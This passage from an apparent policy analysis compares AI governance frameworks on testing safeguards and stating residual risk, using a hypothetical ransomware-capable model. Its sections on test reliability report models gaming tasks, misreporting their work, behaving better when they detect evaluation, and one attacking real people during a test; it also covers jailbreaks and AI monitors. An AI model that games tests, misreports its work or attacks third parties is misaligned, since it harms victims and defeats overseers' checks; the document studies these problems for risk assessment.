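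Appendix 3 sets out how good the testing must be, and Appendix 3.3 deals specifically with mitigations. The signatory must assess their effectiveness "at a breadth and depth appropriate" to how far its finding of acceptable risk depends on them. The ransomware company would need to test its safeguards thoroughly, because without them its expected loss would be four times its limit. A company whose model could barely write working code would need much less evidence that its filter works.

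In these tests, the signatory has to consider how far the mitigations work as planned, how far people have circumvented, deactivated or subverted them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. A red-team result cannot establish that likelihood on its own, because attackers learn and share methods. The signatory also needs other evidence, such as how quickly people broke the safeguards on its earlier models.

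The rest of Appendix 3 applies to evaluations of mitigations as well as to tests of dangerous capabilities. Appendix 3.1 requires high scientific and technical rigour, which has three parts. Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test setting, for example because the sample was large enough and the test questions had not leaked into the training data. External validity means that the result is a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means that other people could get consistent results with the same data, methods and conditions. (The glossary refers readers to Appendix 3.2 for more on rigour, but the requirement is in 3.1.)

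Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, the technical work of getting a model to show what it can do. Signatories must at least match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model, and must minimise the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by deliberately underperforming. This matters for safeguards because weak elicitation produces the same test results as a strong defence.

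Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, and have enough computing power, staff and time. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Where appropriate, the teams also get the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations. AI 800-1 has similar advice about resources, but it doesn't specify how much time teams should have and only suggests that developers consider testing without safeguards.

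A signatory must also give the AI Office material so that it can check the signatory's account. The Model Report includes all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, how the signatory scored them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are too few to check a success rate, but they can show that the attacks were only crude one-line requests, or that the grader marked a partly helpful answer as a refusal.

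### Independent external evaluators

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires testing by independent external evaluators in addition to the signatory's own. The evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience of evaluating models and suitable information security, and must agree to protect any confidential information they need to access. The signatory must give them adequate access, time and other resources, and may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their express permission. Otherwise the signatory could train the model to refuse the exact prompts the evaluators used, which would improve its results on the next test without making it safer.

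The European Commission defines an independent external evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and reaches its conclusions free from the signatory's control. This definition makes it hard to tell whether the ransomware company's hired red team would count as independent. A firm paid for a single project is not dependent on its client in any ordinary sense, but a firm that earned most of its income from one developer would be. The Code does not specify how much of an evaluator's income can come from one client before the evaluator counts as dependent.

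Some testers don't depend on fees from the companies whose models they test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading systems before and after release, and the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* adds that it works with companies to strengthen safeguards based on what it finds. AISI still needs the companies' cooperation to get access to models before release.

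One of the two exceptions to the requirement for external evaluation applies if the signatory looked for evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified those it identified, but still failed to appoint a qualified one. The signatory must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In practice, this should mean a larger safety margin.

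The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must have no materially different way of causing the harm. This saves a company from paying for the same tests on every minor variant. However, a model can serve as the reference if it was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025, the signatory knows enough about it, and the signatory has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Such a model may never have had an external evaluation, and its successor could then go without one too. This gap mostly concerns weaker models, because a model substantially more capable than those of mid-2025 would fail the benchmark condition.

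When outside evaluators take part, the signatory must include any available reports from them in its Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain why it chose those evaluators. These reports let the AI Office compare the signatory's account of its safeguards with the evaluators' account. If no outside evaluators took part, the signatory must justify relying on one of the exceptions. None of the other six documents requires this much.

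Appendix 4.5 of the Code separately covers security mitigations, which protect the model itself from theft. Its provisions include frequent red-teaming of networks and physical access, bug bounties and, where internal expertise is inadequate, regular independent reviews. A company could pass all of these checks and still have a poor ransomware filter, because the filter is a safety mitigation, which is tested under Appendix 3.

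### Auditing a process and testing a model

ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to check that mitigations work, but the requirement applies to the organisation's risk treatment plan. India adopted the international text "without deviations" as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Clause 8.3 requires an organisation to implement its AI risk treatment plan "and verify its effectiveness". If a treatment is not effective, the organisation must review and revalidate that treatment and update the plan. It must also keep records of the results of all its risk treatments. Clause 8.1 adds that the organisation must monitor the effectiveness of individual controls and consider corrective action if they do not achieve the intended results.

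The standard defines effectiveness as the "extent to which planned activities are realized and planned results are achieved", so the evidence an organisation needs depends on what it planned. If the ransomware company plans to keep the red team's success rate below 15%, it needs an attack test. If it plans only for the filter to scan every output, a log showing that the filter ran all year would be enough. The standard requires verification but lets the organisation choose what to verify, so a company with a less ambitious plan will find it easier to comply.

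Other clauses make a very weak plan harder to defend. Clause 9.1 requires the organisation to choose measurement methods that ensure valid results, and to keep evidence of those results. Annex A, a list of reference controls, includes one on defining and documenting measures to verify and validate the AI system, with criteria for their use. An organisation may leave out a control, but must justify doing so.

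An auditor checks whether all this happened. Certification audits usually begin with documents and move on to interviews and samples of records. For the ransomware filter, an auditor might look for the entry in the treatment plan, management's approval of it, the test report, and a record of what the company did about the 20 successful attacks. The auditor might also ask an engineer to show that the filter is running. If there were no test report, the auditor could record a nonconformity, which the company would have to correct. The standard also requires internal audits, by people chosen to ensure that the audits are objective and impartial.

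The auditor would not normally spend two weeks trying to extract ransomware from the model, which takes different skills and serves a different purpose. An audit of a process can find that a company forgot to test one of its products, let an unqualified person run a test, or ignored a bad result. It can cover dozens of systems and give some confidence about the next one the company builds. A test of a model finds weaknesses in one version under one set of conditions, and its results may be out of date once the company changes the filter. But it can find a weakness that nobody in the company knew about and that is therefore missing from the records an auditor reads.

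A company can therefore pass an audit with a dangerous model if it followed a sound procedure but its red team was not very good. Clause 7.2 requires the company to ensure the team is competent, so the auditor could question this, but the standard does not define what makes a ransomware red team competent. A company can also do well on a model test with hardly any process, perhaps because one conscientious engineer ran a thorough test that nobody else knows how to repeat.

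More detailed technical standards would bring the two kinds of check closer together, because an auditor could compare a company's test with an agreed method. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes plans to develop voluntary practices with industry that could later inform such standards. AISI also warns that AI progress has outpaced several existing risk management practices, and that some risks now emerge during development, before many companies run their main tests.

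ISO/IEC 23894, which is advisory, explains the reasoning behind the verification clause. It treats mitigation as a cycle: choose a treatment, carry it out, assess its effectiveness, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if not, treat it further. Monitoring and review should be part of carrying out the treatment, so that the organisation knows its measures have become effective and remain so. The standard also warns that a treatment may fail or create new risks. For instance, a filter that blocked all discussion of encryption would hinder the security staff who defend against ransomware. The cycle separates all four claims, but the advice on how to assess effectiveness is general rather than specific to AI.

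### The AI RMF, its profile and the Seoul commitments

Under MEASURE 1.2 of NIST's AI RMF, organisations regularly assess and update the "effectiveness of existing controls" and the suitability of their metrics. MEASURE 2.6, the outcome on safety and risk tolerance, covers whether mitigations are adequate. It also requires that the system can fail safely, particularly outside the limits of its knowledge. Because MEASURE 2.6 applies to the system as a whole, an organisation could meet it without showing which safeguard was responsible. That is adequate for a release decision but less helpful when an engineer later proposes removing a filter to save money.

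Two further outcomes concern the quality of the evidence. Under MEASURE 2.3, organisations demonstrate performance in conditions similar to deployment. Under MEASURE 2.13, they evaluate whether their testing methods are effective. A company could do this by planting a known weakness in a copy of the system and seeing whether the red team finds it. Under MEASURE 1.3, assessors should include internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both, so a large company can follow the framework without involving anyone from outside.

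The generative AI profile turns these outcomes into more specific suggestions. Organisations should regularly evaluate how people might circumvent safety measures, red-team the system against attacks such as prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that the model reads), and verify that fine-tuning has not compromised its safety and security controls. The advice on fine-tuning is especially useful for a business that adapts someone else's model, because the original developer's test results may no longer hold once the business trains the model on its own customer records, even if nobody meant to weaken the safeguards. The profile also suggests checking that the people who run feedback exercises such as red-teaming did not help develop the same model.

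NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the document that contains the profile, describes the science of AI measurement and safety as generally immature. It notes that systems which restrict their outputs may still produce harmful recommendations in response to novel or less explicit prompts. A list of blocked prompts is therefore poor evidence of how a system will respond to prompts nobody has thought of yet.

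In Seoul, companies agreed that their risk assessments should consider the "efficacy of implemented mitigations". The assessments should also consider results from outside evaluators, such as independent third parties and home governments, "as appropriate". The companies promised to keep investing in their ability to carry out the commitments, including processes to assess and monitor whether mitigations are adequate and to identify more where needed. The pledge does not commit a company to any particular test, so a company could consider efficacy by reading a red team's report or by asking its engineers for their opinion.

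The table grades the seven documents on the two later claims.

| Document | Evidence that mitigations work | Evidence that they are enough | Who should test or check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Explicit, for the treatment plan and its controls | Implied by comparing risks with criteria | Impartial internal auditors, and a certification body if the organisation wants a certificate |
| The Code | Explicit, including under attack | Explicit | The signatory and independent external evaluators, with two exceptions |
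| Seoul commitments | Explicit, but with no set method | Explicit | The company, with outside evaluations as appropriate |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Explicit | Explicit | Left to the organisation |
| AI 800-1, second draft | Explicit, before relying on a safeguard | Explicit | A capable, well-resourced red team, with independence as one factor |
| AI RMF | Explicit | Implied by the outcome that the system is safe | Internal experts who were not front-line developers, independent assessors, or both |
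| Generative AI profile | Explicit | Implied by minimum thresholds for approval | People not directly involved in developing the model |

Every document calls for evidence that mitigations work, but only AI 800-1 and the Code describe in any detail what a convincing attack test involves. Of those two, only the Code also includes a route to an outside check.

### How far the tests can be trusted

Safeguards have improved since NIST called them brittle, but testers still get past them. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems. The government summarised the safeguard results at the time in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The time testers took to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several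 hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. Yet every system they tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass, and protection varied between companies.

These results make the length of a test very important. If a skilled team needs seven hours to find a universal jailbreak, a team that stops after two will probably report no successful attacks, and a company might present this as proof that the model is secure. A better report would state how much time and skill the testers used, so that readers could compare them with what a criminal group might have. The 40-fold increase is real progress against casual misuse, because few people will work for hours on a jailbreak. It is less reassuring against an organised gang, which can spend a day on the task and needs to find the method only once.

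A newer problem is that some models detect when they are being tested. A safeguard test is useful only if the model behaves in it roughly as it would in ordinary use. Detection is therefore a problem only to the extent that it changes the model's behaviour, and there is little evidence about how much it does.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's own assessment of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from automated audits, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. But cheema points out that this figure doesn't show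 whether the choices became safer or more harmful, or by how much. A developer would need to know both to correct its test results for the effect.

A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, a related model, did measure the change. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task with an obvious way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The model cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

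If that result held generally, a tester whose set-up contained cues that it was a test would see only about a fifth of the bad behaviour that occurs without those cues. But it may not, because it comes from a couple of days' work on one artificial task. The researcher, peralice, picked that task because it had seemed the most telling in earlier research, and calls the findings very tentative. The task was also about cheating, so it is indirect evidence about whether a model would refuse to write ransomware.

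The same work also shows why results should be checked by hand. Fable 5.2 had a cheating rate near zero in most of peralice's test environments, and where the automatic grader reported cheating, peralice at first suspected bugs in the grader. A closer look showed that the grader was right, because the model's descriptions of its solutions gave slightly different numbers from those in its code. Someone relying on those descriptions would have recorded the work as honest. This supports the Code's requirement to supply raw samples along with the scores.

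A model's ability to recognise tests matters most when testing mitigations that change its own behaviour, such as refusal training, because the model may refuse more often when it detects a test. A rule that only verified customers can open an account works the same way whether or not the model detects a test. A separate filter falls between these cases. It doesn't depend on whether the main model detects a test, but if that model produces fewer harmful answers during testing, the filter has fewer difficult cases to catch, and its record may look better than it should.

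A model's suspicion that it is being tested is also a poor reason to dismiss a bad result. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had no part in the exercise. Such an attack compromises software or services that other people rely on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation in simulations to find out why. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

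Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. A developer that dismisses such results as artefacts of the test assumes that the model can reliably tell a test from reality, which it could not do in July. Good behaviour from a model that suspects it is being tested deserves more caution, since it may not carry over to ordinary use.

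Many developers now use one AI model to monitor another model's actions and written reasoning and stop it before it does harm. This monitor is a mitigation, so developers need evidence that it works, as they do for a filter. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that make models easy to monitor during AISI's tests of unreleased systems. Many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A monitor that performed well on one model may therefore do worse on the next, even if the monitor itself hasn't changed, which is a strong reason to retest it with each new model.

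Of the seven documents, the Code comes closest to dealing with these problems. It requires signatories to minimise the risk of deception during evaluations, to show that results hold outside the test, and to allow for uncertainty about mitigations in the safety margin. The AI RMF's outcome that tests take place in conditions similar to deployment is also relevant, although NIST wrote it before models could recognise tests this often. AI 800-1's advice on red-teaming concentrates on whether the attackers are good enough, and a developer could follow all of it without asking whether the model behaves differently when the attackers are testers.

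Developers can get some of the missing evidence by running the same safeguard test twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with as few as possible, and reporting the difference. For the ransomware company, a success rate of 10% in both versions would support its claim that the safeguards work. A rate of 10% with the signs and 25% without them would put the model over its limit. However, a model that readily detects tests may also detect the disguised one, and the two rates would then match even if the safeguards worked less well in real use.

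## Stating the risk that remains

When a red team succeeds in 10% of its attempts, the company in the ransomware example knows how often its safeguards fail. It still has to work out what that failure rate means for the people criminals might attack, and record the answer for whoever decides on the release and for later buyers of the model. To do that, it first needs to know what counts as remaining risk, which NIST's framework defines in two ways.

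### Two definitions of residual risk

Residual risk is usually defined as the "risk remaining after risk treatment". This wording comes from ISO Guide 73, a vocabulary of risk management terms, and NIST adopts it in the chapter of the AI RMF that explains what risk is. Later in the framework, MANAGE 1.4 uses a different definition. According to NIST's *Manage*, part of the framework's online Playbook of suggested actions, the outcome is that organisations document negative residual risks, "defined as the sum of all unmitigated risks".

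Suppose a system has two risks, A at 100 and B at 5, measured in the same units. The company cuts A to 10 and does nothing about B. By ISO's definition, the residual risk is 10 plus 5, or 15. A literal reading of MANAGE 1.4 gives only 5, because it counts B as unmitigated but omits the 10 left over from A, which is two thirds of the remaining risk.

The literal reading also rewards token measures. If the company reduces B from 5 to 4.9, it has no unmitigated risks left and can report a residual risk of zero, although 14.9 units remain.

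"Unmitigated" could also mean the part of each risk that the mitigations failed to remove, which gives 15 again. Some test reports call a model without safeguards "unmitigated", and a reader familiar with them might add up the starting values and get 105.

NIST's Playbook partly resolves this. It describes residual risks as those an organisation chooses to accept or transfer, and suggests marking the ones that are "accepted, transferred, or subject to minimal mitigation". B therefore stays on the list, because the token measure that leaves it at 4.9 is minimal mitigation. A is less clear. Its last 10 units belong on the list if the company regards them as a risk it has accepted, but not if it classes A as "mitigated", since a cut from 100 to 10 is more than minimal.

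The rest of the framework makes much better sense with ISO's definition. Under MEASURE 2.6, residual risk must not exceed the organisation's tolerance. On the literal reading, a company with a tolerance of 20 units could cut risk A from 100 units to 90, count only the 5 units of risk B, and pass with 95 units of risk remaining. NIST also wants residual risks documented so that providers fully consider the risks of deployment and end users are informed about harm they might suffer. A record that omitted the larger of two risks would serve neither purpose. An organisation that follows the AI RMF should therefore use ISO's definition and say so. NIST could resolve this in its revision by deleting the words in brackets.

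A statement of residual risk has to make clear whose risk it describes, because a company can transfer its own risk without reducing the harm to others. If the ransomware company buys insurance against lawsuits from victims, its own expected loss falls, but criminals lock just as many files.

### Adding unlike risks

MANAGE 1.4 requires a total, although ISO's definition does not. The example above could give one only because A and B shared a unit. If A's remaining 10 units were thousands of stolen customer records and B's 5 were injuries, the sum of 15 would be meaningless. The company could convert both to money, but it would have to put a price on an injury, and a reader who saw only the total would not know the price it chose. Adding scores is no easier, because two risks rated 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 are not equivalent to one rated 4 unless someone designed the scale that way.

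Expected losses in dollars can be added together even when the risks are related, but the total doesn't show how likely the losses are to happen together. For example, two risks might each have a 1% chance per year of causing a $500 million loss. The expected annual loss is $5 million for each and $10 million in total, whether or not the risks are related. If they are independent, the chance of both happening in the same year is 1 in 10,000. If one jailbreak defeats the safeguards against both, they may always happen together, which would give the company a 1% chance per year of a $1 billion loss.

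Analysts can also count the same harm twice. One may enter a ransomware attack on a hospital as a cyber risk while another enters it as a public health risk. It is safer to list risks separately, note shared causes, and add risks together only where they have the same unit and don't overlap.

### What NIST wants developers to record

MANAGE 1.4 covers residual risks to end users and to "downstream acquirers", the organisations that obtain a system from its developer. NIST suggests that organisations record these risks in their risk response plans and set up procedures for disclosing them to both groups. Developers should also pass on known limitations, requirements for safe operation and suggested warning labels. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool might learn, for example, that the tool misses more tumours in scans from older machines, and that a radiologist should check those scans.

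This list of people is too short to cover misuse. In the ransomware example, the end user is the criminal, and the victims neither bought the model nor used it. A company could follow the wording of MANAGE 1.4 exactly and leave them out. Elsewhere in the framework, NIST writes that residual risk directly affects "end users or affected individuals and communities", which is a good reason to include the victims. MANAGE 1.4 also doesn't specify what form the record should take, so "Some risk of misuse remains" would arguably satisfy it.

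The generative AI profile omits MANAGE 1.4, and its tables go from MANAGE 1.3 to MANAGE 2.2. NIST explains that the profile focuses on the priorities of a public working group (governance, the origin of content, testing before deployment and the disclosure of incidents) and that NIST may add the missing outcomes later. It also states that the actions in the AI RMF and the Playbook already apply to generative AI, so MANAGE 1.4 remains relevant to anyone using the profile. However, a team that treated the profile's tables as a complete checklist could finish them without writing a statement of residual risk.

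No other action in the tables quite amounts to stating the residual risk. The profile repeats MEASURE 2.6, which refers to residual negative risk, but none of the seven actions listed under it is to estimate that risk. The closest is under MANAGE 1.3, where organisations document trade-offs, decision processes and relevant measurements for risks within their tolerance. A company that did this would have most of the material for a statement of residual risk, but might never write one.

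The profile is more helpful on risks that organisations cannot measure. It suggests that they document these risks, explain why they cannot quantify them, and include them in marginal risk. Without such an entry, an unmeasured risk is likely to count as zero in the total. The AI RMF similarly warns that being unable to measure a risk does not mean that the risk is either high or low.

AI 800-1 deals with residual risk most directly of the three. In Practice 5.2, NIST recommends that developers evaluate misuse risk with the safeguards in place "to assess the remaining 'residual risk'". The glossary doesn't define the term, but this wording agrees with ISO's definition. For each deployment, the developer then records how much access people get and the misuse risk it has assessed.

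The ransomware company example shows why the risk needs to be assessed for each deployment. We again assume that the number of attacks is proportional to the red team's success rate.

- Through the public chatbot, the red team succeeds in 10% of attempts, and the expected loss is $3.3 million a year.
- If the company sells access only to vetted customers and the vetting keeps out nine in ten would-be attackers, the loss falls to about $330,000.
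- If customers can fine-tune the model, the red team trains away many of its refusals and succeeds in 40% of attempts. The expected loss is then $13.3 million.

A single figure for "the model" would be badly wrong for at least two of these. If the company offered the chatbot and fine-tuning together, it could not simply add their figures, because criminals would mostly choose the route that worked better. The combined risk would be nearer to $13.3 million than to the $16.6 million sum.

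Developers base these estimates on their own tests and on comparisons with similar models already in use. Under Practice 1.3, they also compare past predictions about those models with what happened, where they can get the information. For example, if a developer predicted that its last model would lead to two attacks a year and then counted six, knowing this would help readers judge its next estimate.

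### The ISO standards and the Seoul pledge

ISO/IEC 42001 implies that an organisation must state its residual AI risks. Under clause 6.1.3, management approves the risk treatment plan and the acceptance of the residual risks, so it needs to know what those risks are. The organisation must also determine levels of risk, taking into account the possible consequences for itself, individuals and societies. But a level can be a single word, so an organisation may meet the standard with very little detail.

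NIST has published a crosswalk, a table that matches each AI RMF outcome to parts of the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. It matches MANAGE 1.4 to the guidance on impact assessments, technical documentation and information for users, and lists the clause on risk treatment under MANAGE 1.3 instead. The match for MANAGE 1.4 makes sense because that outcome is about buyers and users, but a company that relied on the crosswalk might write a good user manual and overlook the residual risks that its own management has to approve. The company needs a statement of residual risk for its management as well as for buyers and users.

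ISO/IEC 23894 is more explicit. It adopts the ISO 31000 guidance that decision-makers and other stakeholders should be aware of the nature and extent of the risk remaining after treatment, and that the organisation should document that risk. To state the extent of a risk, the organisation has to give some indication of its size as well as name it. ISO 31000 also advises analysts to consider how confident they are in their results.

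In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies promise to set out processes for proceeding "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". The words "would stay" make this partly a forecast. A filter that works on launch day but will probably fail within a month doesn't keep the risk below the threshold. Companies also promise to monitor how close a model comes to a threshold, which requires more information than a pass or fail. But the text doesn't define residual risk or commit companies to writing down an estimate for each model.

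### Residual risk under other names in the Code

The Code requires signatories to estimate residual risk, though it doesn't use that phrase. Under Measure 3.4 in the European Commission's chapter, a signatory estimates the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk it has identified. It makes a new estimate each time it adds mitigations and repeats the assessment. The last estimate, made with all the mitigations in place, is the residual risk.

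Measure 7.3 also requires the signatory to give and justify its estimates in its Model Report, and to compare the systemic risks with mitigations implemented to those with the model "fully elicited". Elicitation includes fine-tuning, which can remove a model's refusals, so the fully elicited risk is close to the risk before mitigation. For the ransomware company, the figures would be about $20 million with the model fully elicited and $3.3 million with mitigations.

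The comparison is useful because two models with the same residual risk may depend on their safeguards to very different degrees. Suppose another company's model carries a risk of $4 million without safeguards and $3.3 million with them. If both companies' safeguards stopped working, the second company's risk would still be under a $5 million limit, but the first company's would be four times the limit.

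Success rates with and without safeguards are comparable only if the testers try equally hard in both cases. If the company's best team spends two weeks on the unprotected model and a junior tester spends an afternoon on the protected one, their success rates might be 60% and 2%. The safeguards would appear to cut the success rate by a factor of 30, but some of that difference would be due to the testers' skill and time. Appendix 3.2 sets the same standard of elicitation for every evaluation, which should prevent this. The Model Report must also describe how the signatory elicited the model in each test, so the AI Office can check.

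The Code's glossary also widens the estimate, because "model" generally includes all the versions that together create the risk, including those with few or no mitigations. The ransomware company must therefore also consider the unprotected copy on its servers. If thieves took that copy, the expected loss would return to $20 million a year. With a 5% chance of theft, the overall figure is 95% of $3.3 million plus 5% of $20 million, or about $4.2 million. A 10% chance would bring it to the $5 million limit, even if the filter worked as well as before. In AI 800-1, the developer estimates the risk of theft separately, under Practice 3.1, so a reader who looked only at the assessments for each deployment would miss it.

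A signatory must also explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into AI systems. Measure 7.2 requires it to describe the foreseeable conditions in which its case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. The company in the ransomware example might write that its case would fail if anyone published a jailbreak that an amateur could use.

The table shows what each document requires or recommends. The Code counts as explicit here because risk "with safety and security mitigations implemented" means residual risk.

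| Document | Demand to state the remaining risk | Content of the statement | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | Explicit | Residual risks to acquirers and end users, in any form | Explicit for risks that nobody can or will measure |
| Generative AI profile | Implied | Measurements for risks within tolerance | Explicit for risks that nobody can quantify |
| AI 800-1, second draft | Explicit | Assessed misuse risk for each deployment | Explicit |
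| ISO/IEC 42001 | Implied by management's approval | A level of risk | No specific demand |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Explicit | Nature and extent of the remaining risk | Explicit, through ISO 31000 |
| Seoul commitments | Explicit that companies assess it, but not that they write it down for each model | Position relative to the thresholds | No specific demand |
| The Code | Explicit | Probability and severity for each systemic risk, with a before-and-after comparison | Explicit |

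### Words, matrices, ranges and distributions

Measure 3.4 largely lets the signatory choose the form of the estimate, which may be a word such as "moderate", a matrix pairing a word for probability with one for impact, a matrix with numerical ranges, a probability distribution, or another adequate format. The ransomware company could describe its 1.7 expected attacks a year in any of these ways. For the last two rows below, the example assumes that attacks happen independently and at a steady average rate.

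| Form | The ransomware risk in this form | What a reader cannot tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| One word | "Moderate" | Whether attacks are common and cheap or rare and ruinous |
| Matrix of words | "Probability: likely", "impact: moderate" | What frequency counts as likely and what loss counts as moderate |
| Matrix of ranges | 75–90% chance of at least one attack a year, costing $1–5 million each | How many attacks there may be, and which part of each range is most probable |
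| Distribution | 19% chance of no attacks in a year, 31% of one, 26% of two and 23% of three or more | Whether the assumptions behind the percentages are sound |

A single-word rating is quick to read and can be adequate for sorting dozens of minor risks. It is a poor basis for releasing a dangerous model, because only its author knows how it weighs probability against severity. A matrix of words rates the two separately, but one reader may take "unlikely" to mean 1 in 5 and another 1 in 1,000.

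Ranges of figures solve that problem, but one cell can still cover risks of very different sizes. If a cell covers probabilities of 1% to 10% and losses of $10 million to $100 million, the expected loss could be anything from $100,000 to $10 million. A company could therefore make a risk many times smaller without moving it to another cell, or let one grow by the same amount without anyone noticing.

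The distribution is the most informative form because only it shows how likely a bad year is. At $2 million per attack, losses exceed $5 million in any year with three or more attacks. The chance of such a year is 23%, even though the expected annual loss is only $3.3 million. The company now has to decide whether its limit applies to an average year or a bad one, which it should have settled when it set the limit.

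However, the percentages are less certain than they look. The chance of three or more attacks rises to about 65% if the true average is twice the estimate, and falls to 5% if it is half. The assumption that attacks are independent may also be wrong, since a jailbreak posted on a criminal forum could lead to a dozen attacks in the same week. A distribution therefore needs a note on these assumptions.

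A good compromise between figures and words is to use words with stated meanings, for example "unlikely, meaning a 1–5% chance per year", and to explain where the range came from. Figures can give a false impression of precision when there is little history to base them on, as with engineered epidemics. But an expert who just calls such an event "unlikely" is also guessing its frequency, in a way that is harder to challenge. Stated meanings also help when one company passes a risk statement to another. NIST warns that a developer's ways of measuring risk may not match those of the organisation that deploys the system, so one company's "moderate" may be another's "high".

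### What weak statements leave out

Sometimes a company describes its mitigations instead of the risk. The ransomware company might write that the model has refusal training, an output filter and a team that watches for suspicious accounts. All of this could be true whether the expected loss was $300,000 or $13 million. The Code and AI 800-1 both ask for a risk estimate as well as a list of mitigations, so a company that supplied only the list would clearly have left out the estimate. Such an omission is harder to show under MANAGE 1.4, because the AI RMF gives so little detail about what the documentation should contain.

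A statement can also cover too much with one label. "Cyber risk: low" might refer to both ransomware attacks on small firms and an attack that shuts down a power grid. The Code does not entirely prevent this, because it lists cyber offence as a single risk. Signatories must develop scenarios for each risk, but Measure 3.4 requires an estimate only for the risk, not for every scenario. NIST is more precise in AI 800-1, where it recommends a separate assessment for each threat profile. It notes that criminals and a nation state may use the same capability in different ways, which makes them two profiles. A signatory of the Code could sensibly give each serious scenario its own line in the statement.

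The remaining weakness is that the estimate has no error range. The red team succeeded in 20 of 200 attempts, a rate of 10%, but could easily have had a few more or fewer successes by chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 15%, which corresponds to an expected loss of $2.2 million to $5 million. The top of that range is at the company's limit.

Even this interval covers only chance variation in the sample. It doesn't allow for criminals who are more persistent than the red team, a model that behaves better during tests than in use, or an error in the analysts' starting estimate of ten attacks a year. A larger sample would narrow the interval without making any of these less likely. The company could run 2,000 attempts and report a success rate of 10%, give or take about one percentage point, and its estimate of the losses could still be wrong by a factor of two.

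An adequate statement for the ransomware model would fit in a paragraph. The company would say that the estimate covers the public chatbot with refusal training and the filter switched on, and that the expected loss is $3.3 million, compared with $20 million without safeguards. It would give the range from sampling error and say that the starting figure of ten attacks is a judgement that could be too high or too low by a factor of two. It would also say that the estimate excludes theft of the model, which it assesses separately, and that most of the victims would be people and businesses who had never used the model.

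## Deciding whether to accept the risk, and who decides

Once the ransomware company has stated its residual risk, someone has to act on it. People use the phrase "accepting the risk" loosely for three different things that can happen next:

- A senior manager accepts a particular risk. The manager reads that the model will probably contribute to $3.3 million of ransomware losses a year, agrees to go ahead with that risk, and signs the record.
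- An executive approves a release, deciding that the model will go on sale in a given form on a given date.
- The company releases the model without any recorded decision. An engineer opens access when the tests finish because nobody has objected.

A company can accept a risk, approve a release or record its decision without doing the other two. It might accept the ransomware risk but hold the model back because it costs too much to run. A release committee might approve a launch after checking the model's speed and price, without seeing the risk statement. If the company keeps no record of a release decision, nobody can tell later whether anyone weighed the risk.

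The ISO standards deal mainly with accepting risks, while NIST's documents and the Seoul commitments deal mainly with whether to go ahead. The Code covers both.

### Management's signature under the ISO standards

Clause 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to get approval from "designated management" for both its AI risk treatment plan and its acceptance of the residual AI risks. Both approvals are needed because a manager who approves a plan to install a filter, for example, has not necessarily accepted the risk from attacks that will get past it.

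The organisation chooses which managers to designate. The standard sets no minimum rank and does not exclude a manager whose bonus depends on the launch. The clause also leaves open whether management may accept a risk that fails the organisation's own criteria. An auditor could object that the criteria mean little if managers can override them, and the organisation could reply that its criteria allow exceptions. It is safer to decide in advance who may grant an exception and on what grounds.

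The Cloud Security Alliance's *How to Assess and Treat AI Risks and Impacts with ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024), which the audit firm Schellman first published, gives a real example of risk acceptance. StackAware, a small company certified to the standard, used OpenAI's models and knew that data could leak from one OpenAI customer to another, as it had in early 2023. StackAware accepted this risk because it wanted the products' benefits and lacked the bargaining power to get separate infrastructure. It transferred some of the risk of copyright lawsuits to OpenAI through an indemnity.

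StackAware also listed model collapse as a risk it had avoided, because it did not train the model itself. Model collapse is the decline in quality that can follow from training on AI-generated text. OpenAI might still train on such text, and StackAware accepted that possibility. Someone who searches a risk register only for the word "accepted" could miss a residual risk like this.

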